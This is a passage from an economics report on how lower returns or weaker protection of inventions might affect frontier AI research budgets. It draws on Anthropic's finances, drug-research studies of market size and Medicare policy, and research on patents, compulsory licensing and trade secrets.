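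These contracts tie the budget to past expectations as well as current ones. Anthropic's cash and credit came to $146.6 billion at the end of September, and the share sale added about $79 billion. If the payments after September 2027 are spread evenly and sales cover the company's other costs, that money could meet all the payments until about the start of 2029. Anthropic would not willingly run down its savings like that, but with so much capacity already under contract, its research budget might be slow to shrink if margins fell.

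Investors don't seem to regard the contracts as the main danger. According to MarketWatch, a PitchBook analyst estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. That is a fall of only 11 per cent, even though such a shortfall would be a serious failure.

### Companies with other profits

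Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a profit of about $132 billion for 2025 and spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital projects. Meta reported a profit of about $60 billion and capital spending of about $72 billion. Much of this equipment runs search, advertising and other services, so the capital spending overstates what either company spends on frontier models. Both still earn enough to pay for a frontier training run without selling access to the resulting model.

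Meta uses its models in its own apps and earned little from selling them before Muse Wonder, so token prices matter less to it than to Anthropic. Google sells its models but can also use them to protect its search business, which a competitor's better chatbot might damage. Losing that business could cost Google far more than poor returns on Gemini.

The leading Chinese developers have a similar mixture of funders. Alibaba can recover the cost of its models through its cloud business. DeepSeek began inside the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Moonshot has no older business to fund it, and it probably earns little on its models, given the thin margins that Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply.

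A profitable parent company still expects something in return. Its shareholders accept large AI budgets because they think AI will protect or enlarge the rest of the business, and they could change their minds if cheap models seemed to do the same job.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Companies that sell compute benefit when developers buy more of it, and several now lend developers the money or guarantee their debts. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. These sums total nearly as much as Anthropic raised by selling shares. Amazon had also put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes by 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic can draw on Amazon's credit facility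 as Amazon delivers compute. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a PitchBook analyst described a similar arrangement in which Nvidia backs large debts for OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic. They also rent compute to it, use its models and sell competing ones. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that they might prioritize their own computing needs and learn about its plans from its orders. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. SpaceX recently reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits to its AI business. These rivals can therefore still earn money when a customer chooses Claude over their own models.

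Lower model margins can benefit suppliers, because cheaper models attract more users and those users need chips. But less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Research made up most of the rest, so a developer that stopped training frontier models would cancel a large part of its orders. Suppliers therefore have a reason to keep frontier research going until serving cheap models uses as many chips as that research does.

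Supplier finance also depends on someone earning a profit. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic's sales don't cover the rent, Broadcom could have to repay much of that debt. Broadcom's profit on the chips makes it better able to take this risk than a bank, but it still relies on Anthropic's future revenue.

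### Mission, rivalry and national power

Martens suggests three motives beyond economic calculation. Many AI researchers want to do good with the technology. No technology company dares to be the first to cut its investment. And the United States and China treat AI as a military technology that they can't risk losing.

Researchers' ideals probably affect what developers do more than who pays them. OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation, and Martens attributes its later change to the very large investments AI had come to require. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission and the people it affects against shareholders' financial interests. Its leaders have given up some revenue for their principles. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use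 its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could also drive away other customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company willing to lose sales over a principle might keep training frontier models at a loss if it thought its mission required that, but only until its money ran out.

The game of chicken depends on profit more than Martens' label suggests. Companies keep spending because they are afraid to miss a large opportunity, and investors mark down the shares of those that slow down. If investors decided that the opportunity was small, they might instead punish the companies that kept spending. Even then, companies that expect AI to build better AI could keep competing for a while. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic plans to have its models improve their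 successors and claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. A developer that believes this would be reluctant to stop over a year or two of poor margins. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Of the motives for funding frontier models, national rivalry depends least on profit margins. Martens, drawing on work by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, thinks the United States and China can't leave the race whatever it costs. But Martens offers little evidence about how much either government would pay, and the quarrel with Anthropic suggests that Washington won't support a leading developer unconditionally. So far, governments have mattered to these companies more as customers and regulators than as funders, though a crisis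 could change that. Nolan's account of the risks in Anthropic's prospectus includes nationalisation, which would replace the company's private funders altogether.

### If margins on models fell

If cheaper rivals had forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 30 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and customers had bought no more, its revenue would have been about $11.9 billion. Its operating loss would have grown from $0.6 billion to about $5.7 billion, a rate of about $23 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that for some time. It would probably start by renting less compute at short notice, since that was the more expensive half of its compute bill and the easiest to stop. If customers still needed the models, most of the reduction would have to come from research.

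Larger cuts would come when Anthropic needed new investors or suppliers wanted better financial security before building more. OpenAI would probably face them sooner, because it expects to need outside money for longer. These two companies account for a large part of frontier spending, and nearly all of their spending depends on current or future profit from selling models.

Google is the funder most likely to keep investing. It has other income, its own chips and a search business to defend, and it would be well placed to win customers from any developer that cut back. Meta could keep investing too, but it has less to gain from selling models and no cloud business to help cover the cost, so its spending depends more on what its leaders believe AI will do for its apps. Nvidia, Broadcom and the cloud companies would keep financing any company that could still buy large amounts of compute,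 but they would probably lend less to developers that rely on model sales alone.

A government could step in if the private funders left, but it would be very expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute alone cost nearly $40 billion a year. Dean Ball recalled lobbyists asking for a federal data centre that would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. That would equal between a few months and several years of Anthropic's compute costs at that rate.

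## What happened to drug research when expected revenue changed

The most direct evidence on how research responds to expected revenue comes from drug research. A drug company, like an AI developer, spends heavily before it has anything to sell and hopes to earn the money back from sales.

Drugs also suit this kind of study. A patent on a molecule keeps copies off the market, so most of the revenue goes to the company that paid for the research. Economists can predict much of that revenue from the age of the population and the generosity of its insurance. New drugs are easy to count because each one needs a regulator's approval.

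The main difficulty in measuring how revenue affects drug research is that new drugs also create revenue. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 2009 newspaper report on gout, whose existing treatments had sales of only $53.4 million a year. One company hoped to sell $1 billion a year of a new gout drug. If it had succeeded, its research would have expanded the gout market nearly twentyfold, and anyone comparing sales with research would have mistaken the effect for the cause. Economists therefore look for changes in revenue that drug research did not cause.

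### Larger markets and new drugs

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) studied how the ageing of the American population between 1970 and 2000 affected the development of new drugs. People of different ages need different medicines, so changes in the number of people in each age group show how much the potential market for each type of drug grew. When that market grew by 1 per cent, about 6 per cent more new drugs entered it. Many of these were generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, and without them the figure was about 4 per cent. This implies that a market 20 per cent larger would attract about twice as many new non-generic drugs.

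Dubois and colleagues found a far weaker response in broader data. They counted drugs with a new active ingredient launched anywhere in the world and used sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. To exclude sales growth caused by the new drugs themselves, they predicted sales from national income and the number of deaths from each group of diseases. A 10 per cent increase in market size led to only about 2.3 per cent more new drugs, or one additional drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. That figure is plausible because making and distributing drugs takes about half of revenue, and the remaining $1.25 billion is a little more than accounting estimates of the cost of inventing a drug, which range from $800 million to $1 billion.

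A larger market may attract more competitors, which reduces profit margins, and companies may make the easiest discoveries first. Margins may also be higher in the United States than elsewhere, so studies that use only American data, such as Acemoglu and Linn's, may find a stronger incentive.

### Vaccines and Medicare

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that were meant to get more people vaccinated but also made vaccines more profitable. A 1986 scheme protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination.

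Finkelstein compared the affected vaccines with vaccines for 26 other diseases that relied on similar science but gained nothing from the policies. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards, they started 1.2 to 1.3 more a year than the trend for the other vaccines would predict. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until the data ended in 1999.

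The response looks smaller when measured in dollars. The extra trials cost roughly $20 million a year per disease, while the hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected annual revenue by an average of $308 million, so each extra dollar of expected revenue led to about 6 cents of research spending. The number of vaccines reaching the market rose only after seven years or more. Finkelstein found no clear effect on animal tests or patents, which come earlier in the process, and judged that for most of the diseases the extra research only took sales from competing firms.

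Congress made a larger change in 2003, when it passed Medicare Part D, a subsidised prescription drug benefit that began in 2006. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2008), in *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D*, sorted drugs into 27 categories and compared those that Medicare patients used heavily with those they seldom used. In a category with the average Medicare share, 42 per cent of prescriptions, companies started 40 per cent more trials after 2003 than the earlier trend predicted. Trials for cancer and chronic lung disease increased less. Medicare had already paid for many of those drugs before Part D, so the smaller increase supports the explanation that Part D caused the rise in trials.

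Some of this research may have replaced research on other drugs. Late-stage trials fell below their trend in categories where Medicare's share was 20 per cent or lower, and the industry's total research spending grew more slowly for a while after 2003. If a company moves a trial from a young person's disease to an old person's, a comparison between categories counts the move twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other, and so overstates the change in total research. Finkelstein checked for this in vaccines and found that trials for the unaffected diseases were also rising. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* compares drugs with other industries and finds that drug innovation rose in relative terms between 2004 and 2007, probably because of Part D, but the financial crisis obscures what happened next.

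The extra money from Part D seems to have paid mostly for products close to existing ones. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* found that most of the new biotechnology products that Part D encouraged were for diseases that already had several treatments. Products for rare diseases did not increase, nor did those that regulators put on a faster track. *Market Size and Research* examined the biomedical science that precedes product development and found no effect in the decade after Part D began. If lower revenue has the reverse effect, companies would first give up near-copies of existing products, and the research behind breakthroughs would change much less.

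### Patents that run out during the trial

Revenue also depends on how many years of protected sales a drug gets. An American patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they start testing a drug on people. A drug that reaches the market 6 years after filing has 14 years of protection left, while one that takes 15 years has 5.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that private companies' cancer research was skewed away from projects that need long trials. Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are short, because researchers soon learn whether patients are living longer, while trials of early-stage treatments and of prevention take much longer. The paper offers two possible causes, the fixed patent term and companies' impatience for results. Only the first concerns the ability to capture returns. The finding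 is also about which projects companies choose, so it doesn't measure how much total research spending changes with expected revenue.

### What a 30 per cent fall in revenue would do

Dubois and colleagues also review earlier estimates. Giaccotto and colleagues found that 1 per cent higher drug prices were associated with 0.58 per cent more research spending. Civan and Maloney found that a 1 per cent higher expected American launch price was associated with 0.5 per cent more drugs in development. Lichtenberg found that when a disease caused 1 per cent more ill health, companies launched 1.3 per cent more drugs for it. The review puts the elasticity at 2.75 in Finkelstein's study and 2.8 in a later version of Blume-Kohout and Sood's.

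To compare these estimates, suppose that expected revenue falls by 30 per cent. Multiplying 30 per cent by an elasticity of 4 would give an impossible 120 per cent loss of new drugs, so the calculation below applies each elasticity to a series of small falls that together make 30 per cent. The share of new drugs that remains is then 0.7 raised to the power of the elasticity. The calculation treats the price and ill-health estimates as if they measured revenue.

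| Study | What it counted | Elasticity | Change after a 30% fall in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | New drugs worldwide | 0.23 | −8% |
| Civan and Maloney | Drugs in development | 0.5 | −16% |
| Giaccotto and colleagues | Research spending | 0.58 | −19% |
| Lichtenberg | New drugs worldwide | 1.3 | −37% |
| Finkelstein | Vaccines | 2.75 | −63% |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Early-stage trials | 2.8 | −63% |
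| Acemoglu and Linn | New nongeneric drugs in the US | 4 | −76% |

Some of this spread comes from what each study counted. Trials can respond within a year, while approvals take most of a decade. Trials may also respond more strongly, because companies with a bigger market can afford to test weaker candidates, fewer of which succeed. But Acemoglu and Linn counted new drugs, as Dubois and colleagues did, and Acemoglu and Linn's estimate implies a fall more than nine times as large. The source of the revenue data and the method of comparison matter at least as much as what the studies counted.

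Nearly all these estimates also come from markets that grew. A company that loses revenue has already built its laboratories and paid for its unfinished trials, so it may cut research more slowly than it would have expanded it if revenue had grown.

Research spending is the most useful of these quantities for AI because it corresponds to a developer's budget. The 19 per cent fall is about half the 40 per cent that the budget formula gives when β is 0.3. One weakness of the spending estimate is that higher prices give drug companies more cash as well as better prospects, and either could explain the extra research. This weakness matters less for a developer such as Anthropic, which now pays for much of its research out of sales.

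### The dispute over Medicare's negotiated prices

The United States has since begun to reduce drug revenue through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which requires Medicare to negotiate the prices of some top-selling drugs that have no generic competitor. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of laws for Congress, expected the law to prevent only about 1 per cent of new drugs over 30 years, or 13 of 1,300 (CBO, 2023).

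CBO estimated a loss of only 1 per cent of new drugs, mainly because it expected global revenue from new drugs to fall by only 1 to 3 per cent. The expected fall was small because companies can charge more when they launch a drug, the negotiated price applies only after about a decade on the market, and the law covers only Medicare. Together, these figures imply an elasticity between a third and one.

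An earlier House bill, H.R. 3, would have cut revenue much more. CBO expected it to reduce global revenue for new drugs by 19 per cent but the number of new drugs by only 3 per cent in the first decade, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *CBO Updates Model for Assessing Policy Changes on Drug Innovation*. Companies had already done much of the work on drugs due in those years, so the first-decade figure understates the long-term loss. Using a later model, CBO estimated that a similar bill would result in 21 to 59 fewer drugs over three decades, according to Craven (2021) in *CBO*. For another, milder proposal, CBO estimated a loss of one drug in the first decade, four in the second and five in the third, according to The Hill.

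Other economists expected much larger losses. Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie of the University of Chicago estimated in 2021 that a version of the price-negotiation bill would cut revenue by 12 per cent and research spending by 18.5 per cent, leading to 135 fewer drugs by 2039. They assumed a larger loss of revenue than CBO did and a stronger response from drug companies. With their 12 per cent revenue loss but the elasticity of 0.23 from Dubois and colleagues, about 38 of 1,300 drugs would be lost. With CBO's upper figure of 3 per cent but Philipson and Durie's response, about 60 would be lost, if drugs fell in proportion to research.

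In *Investors and executives urge the Congressional Budget Office to adopt changes*, investors argue that CBO should model discounted profit instead of revenue, and account for how later fundraising reduces an early investor's share. Suppose a company expects a drug to bring in $1.2 billion in today's money and to cost $1.1 billion to develop and make. A 3 per cent fall in revenue removes $36 million, which is more than a third of the $100 million profit. The investors think the law has almost eliminated the incentive to fund the earliest work on small-molecule drugs (mostly pills) for diseases of ageing. Medicare can impose negotiated prices on these drugs after nine years, compared with 13 for biological drugs, and the investors want 13 years for both.

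Lower expected profits discourage drug development, but mainly for projects that would barely break even. Medicare negotiates prices for its biggest sellers, and a company that expects a blockbuster will probably develop it anyway. Early investors, however, can't tell which drugs will become blockbusters. Girvan, of the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, a think tank, estimated that the first ten negotiated prices would result in only 0.62 fewer new drugs. Later rounds of negotiation will add to that loss.

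The law may also affect what companies do with drugs they already have. Axelsen (2024), in *Lower Health Care Costs for Americans*, told a Senate committee that changes in expected rewards affect which medical conditions companies seek approval for, as well as the number of drugs. CBO had not assessed the effect on conditions. A company with only a few years left before negotiation has less reason to pay for a trial in a second disease, and a count of new drugs would not include that loss.

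There is still little evidence from after the law passed. In late 2023 CBO found no systematic fall in the share of venture capital going to drug companies, which had been rising. But its data didn't separate early-stage research from other investment, and a share can rise while the total falls. The first negotiated prices took effect only in 2026, and CBO (2026) said it would use experience with those prices in its analysis of a bill on other Medicare drugs. Most drugs approved in 2026 were in development before the law passed, so approvals can't yet show much effect.

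Drug companies may have lost less revenue than either side assumed, although the law also makes them pay a larger share of some patients' costs. In July 2026 CBO reported that negotiation and the penalties for raising prices faster than inflation had saved less than it first estimated, and that the law's cap on patients' own costs had led people to use more prescription drugs than expected. CBO now expects the law's drug provisions to add to the deficit through 2031, when it had first expected them to save $129 billion.

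### From drugs to AI

These studies mostly measure how drug research responded when the number of paying customers changed. A weaker ability to capture returns in AI would instead make products easier for competitors to copy. Losing patients or insurance coverage hurts every company in the market, but easier copying takes revenue from the leader while giving its competitors knowledge they can use in their own research. Total AI research should therefore fall by less than it would after an equal loss of customers.

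Copying also lowers prices, and a price cut reduces gross profit more than losing the same percentage of customers does. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 per cent of its revenue on compute to serve customers, so a 30 per cent price cut with no new customers would reduce its gross profit by about 35 per cent. Production and distribution costs for drugs are nearer half of revenue, so the same price cut would reduce a drug company's gross profit by a larger percentage.

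Patents make a larger difference to how long the profit lasts. A successful drug can be sold for a decade or more before copies arrive and the price falls sharply. Leerink's *We cannot detect if there is a market failure at 9 years* found that generics were 87 to 99 per cent cheaper than the original's launch price for four drugs that had faced generics for more than a year. AI developers usually have only a few months before an open-weight model catches up. A drug company can recover from a bad year while its patent lasts, but an AI developer may never make up a few months of lost sales, which makes AI budgets more sensitive to lost revenue.

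Development times also suggest that AI investment would respond more strongly to prices than drug research does, at least at first. *Is the price right?* describes drug development as often taking more than a decade, with an average success rate below 10 per cent. A company choosing a molecule today has to guess at prices in the late 2030s and may pay little attention to this year's. An AI developer sets a training budget for a model that it will probably sell within a year or two, so current prices are a much better guide. Long contracts for compute would delay its response, but by a few years rather than a decade.

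Regulators require drugs to pass trials, and the cost of those trials doesn't shrink with expected sales, so companies respond to a smaller market by abandoning some drugs completely. An AI developer can instead train a somewhat smaller model or release one a few months later. Counts of new drugs therefore exaggerate how often lower returns would stop a developer from releasing its next model, and they are little help in estimating how much worse that model would be.

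Market growth would hide much of the effect. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent in a single quarter of 2026, so a developer could lose 30 per cent of the revenue it had expected and still earn more than it did six months earlier. Its budget might keep rising, but more slowly. An elasticity estimated from drug research would still apply to the gap between that budget and the one the developer would otherwise have had, but nobody can observe the second budget.

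Competition among AI developers should make their investment less sensitive to expected revenue than drug research is. A drug company that cuts research on heart disease still has patents on the heart drugs it already sells. An AI developer that cuts its next training run starts losing customers to competitors' newer models within months, so it has a strong reason to cut other spending first. It can do this only while it can pay for training, so investment could fall only slightly for a few years and then drop suddenly when a company leaves the race.

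These differences don't all have effects in the same direction, and no study measures their combined effect. For a 30 per cent fall in returns across the whole AI industry, the drug-spending estimate is a reasonable starting point. It implies that AI research spending would fall by about 20 per cent, though anything from 10 to 40 per cent seems possible. Frontier spending could fall by more if only the most capable models became less profitable. Developers could then move researchers and compute to cheaper models or to applications, much as drug companies seem to have moved trials towards diseases that Medicare had made more profitable.

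## What happened to innovation when patents and secrecy were strengthened or weakened

Economists have also studied legal changes that made inventions harder or easier to copy. These studies are closer than the drug studies to the situation AI developers would face if they lost some of their protection. Much of this work covers electronics, software, chemicals and genetics, where, as in AI, each invention builds on earlier ones.

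Stronger protection gives an original innovator a reason to spend more on its next invention. It can also stop others from building on existing inventions, or make them pay to do it. Most studies measure this later work, which economists call follow-on innovation, because data on it are easier to get. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so economists can count citations, whereas companies rarely disclose what they spent on a particular line of research.

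How fast the frontier advances depends mainly on what the original innovators spend. If Anthropic had to publish Claude's weights, thousands of companies might build products on them, and a study of follow-on innovation would show a large gain. But none of those companies would have paid for a larger training run. Follow-on work advances the frontier only if a follower can afford to overtake the leader, or if the leaders learn from each other.

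### Stronger patents and research budgets

Before 1988, a Japanese patent usually covered one narrow claim, which defines what the inventor owns. If an ingredient could make up 10 to 50 per cent of a new material, the company could patent only the percentage it had used. In 1988, mainly under pressure from the United States, Japan began to allow broader patents with many claims. Sakakibara and Branstetter (2001), in *Do stronger patents induce more innovation?*, followed 307 publicly traded Japanese manufacturers from 1981 to 1994 to find out whether they did more research after the change.

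The reform applied to every company at once, so Sakakibara and Branstetter had no unaffected group for comparison. They looked for a jump in research spending around 1988, after allowing for each company's sales, market value and usual level of spending. Spending had been rising since 1983, but it dipped by about 3 per cent in 1988 and didn't start rising again until 1990. Companies that had patented heavily before the reform increased their spending by less than the others. Drug companies also gained up to five extra years of protection, to make up for slow safety reviews, but their spending did not measurably rise.

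The companies did change how they patented. The average patent had 1.2 claims in 1987 and 3.8 in 1993. But their patenting in the United States, where the rules had stayed the same, did not accelerate. Managers told Sakakibara and Branstetter that outside agents or a separate department often handled patents, so the people planning research may have paid little attention to the reform.

The United States strengthened patents in 1982, when it sent all patent appeals to a single court that turned out to favour patent holders. Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The patent paradox revisited*, studied 95 American semiconductor companies from 1979 to 1995. Between 1982 and 1992 the industry's patents per million dollars of research doubled from about 0.3 to 0.6, while the figure barely changed in manufacturing as a whole and fell in drugs. Yet companies already in the industry before 1983 went on to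 spend a slightly smaller share of their sales on research than they had earlier. Hall and Ziedonis warn that other influences on research spending could have hidden an effect of stronger patents.

In interviews, the companies explained why they wanted so many patents. In 1986 a court order forced Kodak out of the instant-camera business for infringing Polaroid's patents, and Kodak later had to pay Polaroid more than $900 million. A chip maker with a factory worth hundreds of millions of dollars could not risk a similar order to stop production, so it collected patents to trade with anyone who might sue. One manufacturer increased its yearly applications from around 100 to more than 650 in three years while its research budget stayed about the same, mostly by patenting inventions it already had.

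Stronger patents may have helped newcomers more. Companies that designed chips but had no factories became much more common after 1986, and those founded after 1982 took out almost five times as many patents as comparable companies. They told Hall and Ziedonis that they needed patents to raise money from investors. Patents were probably not the only cause of this growth, because the industry also adopted a standard manufacturing process around then, which made it easier to separate design from production.

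In the 1990s, American courts and the patent office made software easier to patent. Bessen and Hunt (2007), in *An Empirical Look at Software Patents*, found that large manufacturers obtained most of the new software patents and software publishers only 5 per cent. An earlier version of the paper also found that companies whose patents shifted more towards software spent a smaller share of their sales on research. By a rough calculation in the paper, industrial research would have been about 10 per cent higher at the end of the decade without this effect.

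That result is controversial, and the abstract of the 2007 version leaves it out. Companies chose how many software patents to seek, so some other factor might have affected both their patenting and their research. Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten also objected that the definition of a software patent was far too broad. Bessen and Hunt replied that they had tested for bias from companies' choices and found none. Hall and MacGarvie found that the stock market valued software patents more highly after the patent office changed its treatment of them in 1995. The patents may therefore have become more valuable without leading their owners to do more research.

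Lerner (2009), in *The Empirical Impact of Intellectual Property Rights on Innovation*, studied 177 changes in patent policy in 60 countries over 150 years, because any single reform can coincide with other events. Stronger patents might lead people to patent more of the same inventions, so Lerner also counted the patents each country's residents applied for in Great Britain, where policy had been fairly stable. From two years before a country strengthened its patents to two years after, its residents' British applications fell by about 100 (roughly 14 per cent of the average) relative to an index of ten countries with long records. Foreigners' applications in the reforming country rose by 35 to 40 per cent of the average, so the reforms did make its patents more attractive.

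The fall in British applications after patents were strengthened is weak evidence that stronger patents do harm. Applications also fell relative to the index after changes that weakened protection or had mixed effects, which suggests that something besides the reforms was reducing them. Lerner adds that patents are a crude measure of innovation and that research may take longer than a few years to respond. In *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years* (2002), a longer version of the study, Lerner found that strengthening patents had less effect in countries that were poorer or already had strong patents.

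These studies give little reason to expect stronger patents to raise research spending much in most industries, but they don't show that companies ignore expected profit. Managers in the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys said patents protect only a small part of the profit from most inventions, so even much stronger patents might barely change what research earns. If Japan's reform raised expected profit by 5 per cent, the elasticity of 0.58 from drug research would predict about 3 per cent more spending. Sakakibara and Branstetter's estimates had margins of error of six percentage points or more in each direction, so they could easily have missed an increase that small. The result for Japanese drug companies is harder to explain this way, because patents matter so much to them, but it rests on only 26 companies.

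### When others gained the right to use a patent

During the First World War the United States confiscated the American patents of German companies, and from 1919 it licensed some of them to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided chemical inventions into 7,248 narrow technical categories, of which 336 contained a licensed patent. Patents by American inventors rose by about 20 per cent more in those 336 categories than in the rest.

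American companies chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields where they were about to invent more anyway. To check for this, Moser and Voena repeated the analysis using all the confiscated patents available for licensing, and the estimates were similar. They also found no such effect on French inventors, who could not obtain the licences.

The licences took eight or nine years to have their full effect, partly because a patent leaves out much of what a manufacturer needs to know. BASF had withheld important information from its patent on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate it. Licences also did more for the companies that used them. At the chemical company Du Pont, for example, its own licences had about four times the effect of those held by other firms. An AI company that downloads another developer's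 weights has a working model much sooner than these firms could start production.

*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) studied the original innovators in this case, the Germans whose patents the Americans used. It examined 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 and compared 101 research fields in which the United States had licensed German patents with 111 in which it had not. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in the licensed fields than the comparison predicted, an increase of 28 per cent. Some of these were probably minor patents meant to block competitors, but patents that their owners paid to renew for at least five years, which was expensive in Germany, still rose by 17 per cent.

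The result was stronger for the companies that had lost control of their patents. The fifty German firms that had at least one patent licensed, including Bayer and BASF, patented almost twice as much as before in the affected fields, compared with other firms. Baten and colleagues think the threat of competition was responsible, because the increase was largest in fields that had little competition before. This fits Aghion and colleagues' prediction that companies sometimes do more research to escape their rivals.

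But Baten and colleagues counted patents, and a company can patent more without spending more on research. German firms also lost exclusive use of their patents in only one foreign market, the United States. They could still sell at home and elsewhere, and they soon took out new American patents. An AI developer whose weights anyone could download would face copies in every country at once.

In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. In an earlier version of the paper, Watzinger and colleagues (2017) estimated that follow-on innovation rose by 17 per cent, mainly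 because of young and small companies.

The lasting gain in innovation came only outside telecommunications. Bell made its own telephone equipment, so a newcomer with free access to Bell's patents still had few customers for a better telephone exchange. Bell also kept its telephone monopoly, so the settlement took away little of the income that paid for its research. Bell's response would therefore be a poor guide to how a company that relies on selling its inventions would respond.

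### When a court cancels a patent

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, compared patents that the American appeals court for patents cancelled with patents that it upheld. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges are more willing than others to declare a patent invalid, so one of two similar patents can be cancelled and the other upheld by chance. They found that cancellation raised later citations of a patent by about 50 per cent. The increase was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, and it came mostly from small firms that built on large firms' patents.

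In *Patent Rights, Innovation, and Firm Exit* (2018), Galasso and Schankerman studied the companies that lost the patents. Small and medium-sized companies patented less afterwards, especially if they had many large competitors, and some stopped patenting altogether. Large companies patented as much as before but moved towards different technologies.

Company size may help explain why German chemical firms responded as they did. Bayer had 551 licensed patents and a broad business to defend, so it could respond to the loss by inventing something new. A small company with one valuable patent may lose the income that pays for its research and its ability to attract investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are enormous, but they depend on a few closely related products, so in that respect they resemble Galasso and Schankerman's small firms more than Bayer or Google does.

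### Genes protected by contract and genes protected by patent

Between 1999 and 2001, the American company Celera sequenced the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project. It sold access to its data under contracts that restricted how customers could use it. Its control over the data for each gene ended when the public project published its own sequence of that gene, up to two years later.

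*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013) compared the genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with genes that were already public. Follow-on research and product development were 20 to 30 per cent lower for Celera's genes, with fewer scientific publications and fewer diagnostic tests. The gap did not disappear once the data became free, so even a short period of private control seems to have had lasting effects.

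Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found by contrast that gene patents had no meaningful effect on scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. Since an applicant with an important gene might try harder to get a patent, they also used differences in how often patent examiners approve applications.

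The two results may differ because a patent holder has to publish the invention. Scientists could read a patented gene sequence and work on it, and many probably ignored the patent, but they had to accept Celera's terms to see its data. AI developers' protection is much more like Celera's. They keep their weights and methods private, sell access under contracts that forbid copying, and expect a competitor to match them soon.

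Neither study shows how much the original innovators' budgets depended on protection. The public project would have sequenced the genome whether or not Celera made money. No government is paying for a public version of the next frontier AI model, so the gain in follow-on research from releasing Celera's data earlier is weak evidence about whether anyone would have paid for the data without Celera or the public project.

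### Secrets and employees

Studies of secrecy and job mobility are more relevant to AI than studies of patents, because AI developers protect most of what they know through secrecy and skilled staff. Weaker patents let competitors use inventions they could already read about, but weaker secrecy lets them learn something new, which may improve their own research while the leader's profit falls.

From the 1980s, American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in different years. The Act strengthened protection more in some states than in others because their courts had previously treated secrets differently. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, used these differences to compare manufacturers in states that had changed their law with those in states that had not. Stronger protection was associated with more research spending by larger companies and companies in high-technology industries.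 This is some of the most relevant evidence for frontier AI because it concerns the original innovators' spending and a form of protection that they use.

Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, studied a rule that courts in some states use to protect companies' secrets. It lets an employer stop an employee from taking a new job if the employee would inevitably reveal its secrets there. After states adopted the rule, their inventors patented less than inventors elsewhere. Companies may have kept some inventions secret that they would otherwise have patented, but Contigiani and colleagues thought this explained only part of the fall. They suggest that inventors who can't easily change jobs have less reason to impress other employers.

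Non-compete agreements bar employees from joining a competitor for some time. Michigan made them enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors' job changes then fell by about 8 per cent compared with states that still did not enforce them. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared states whose rules changed between 1991 and 2014 with states whose rules did not. It found that an average-sized increase in enforceability led to 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents over the following ten years. Stricter rules also reduced job changes and the number of new companies in innovative industries, so knowledge probably spread more slowly.

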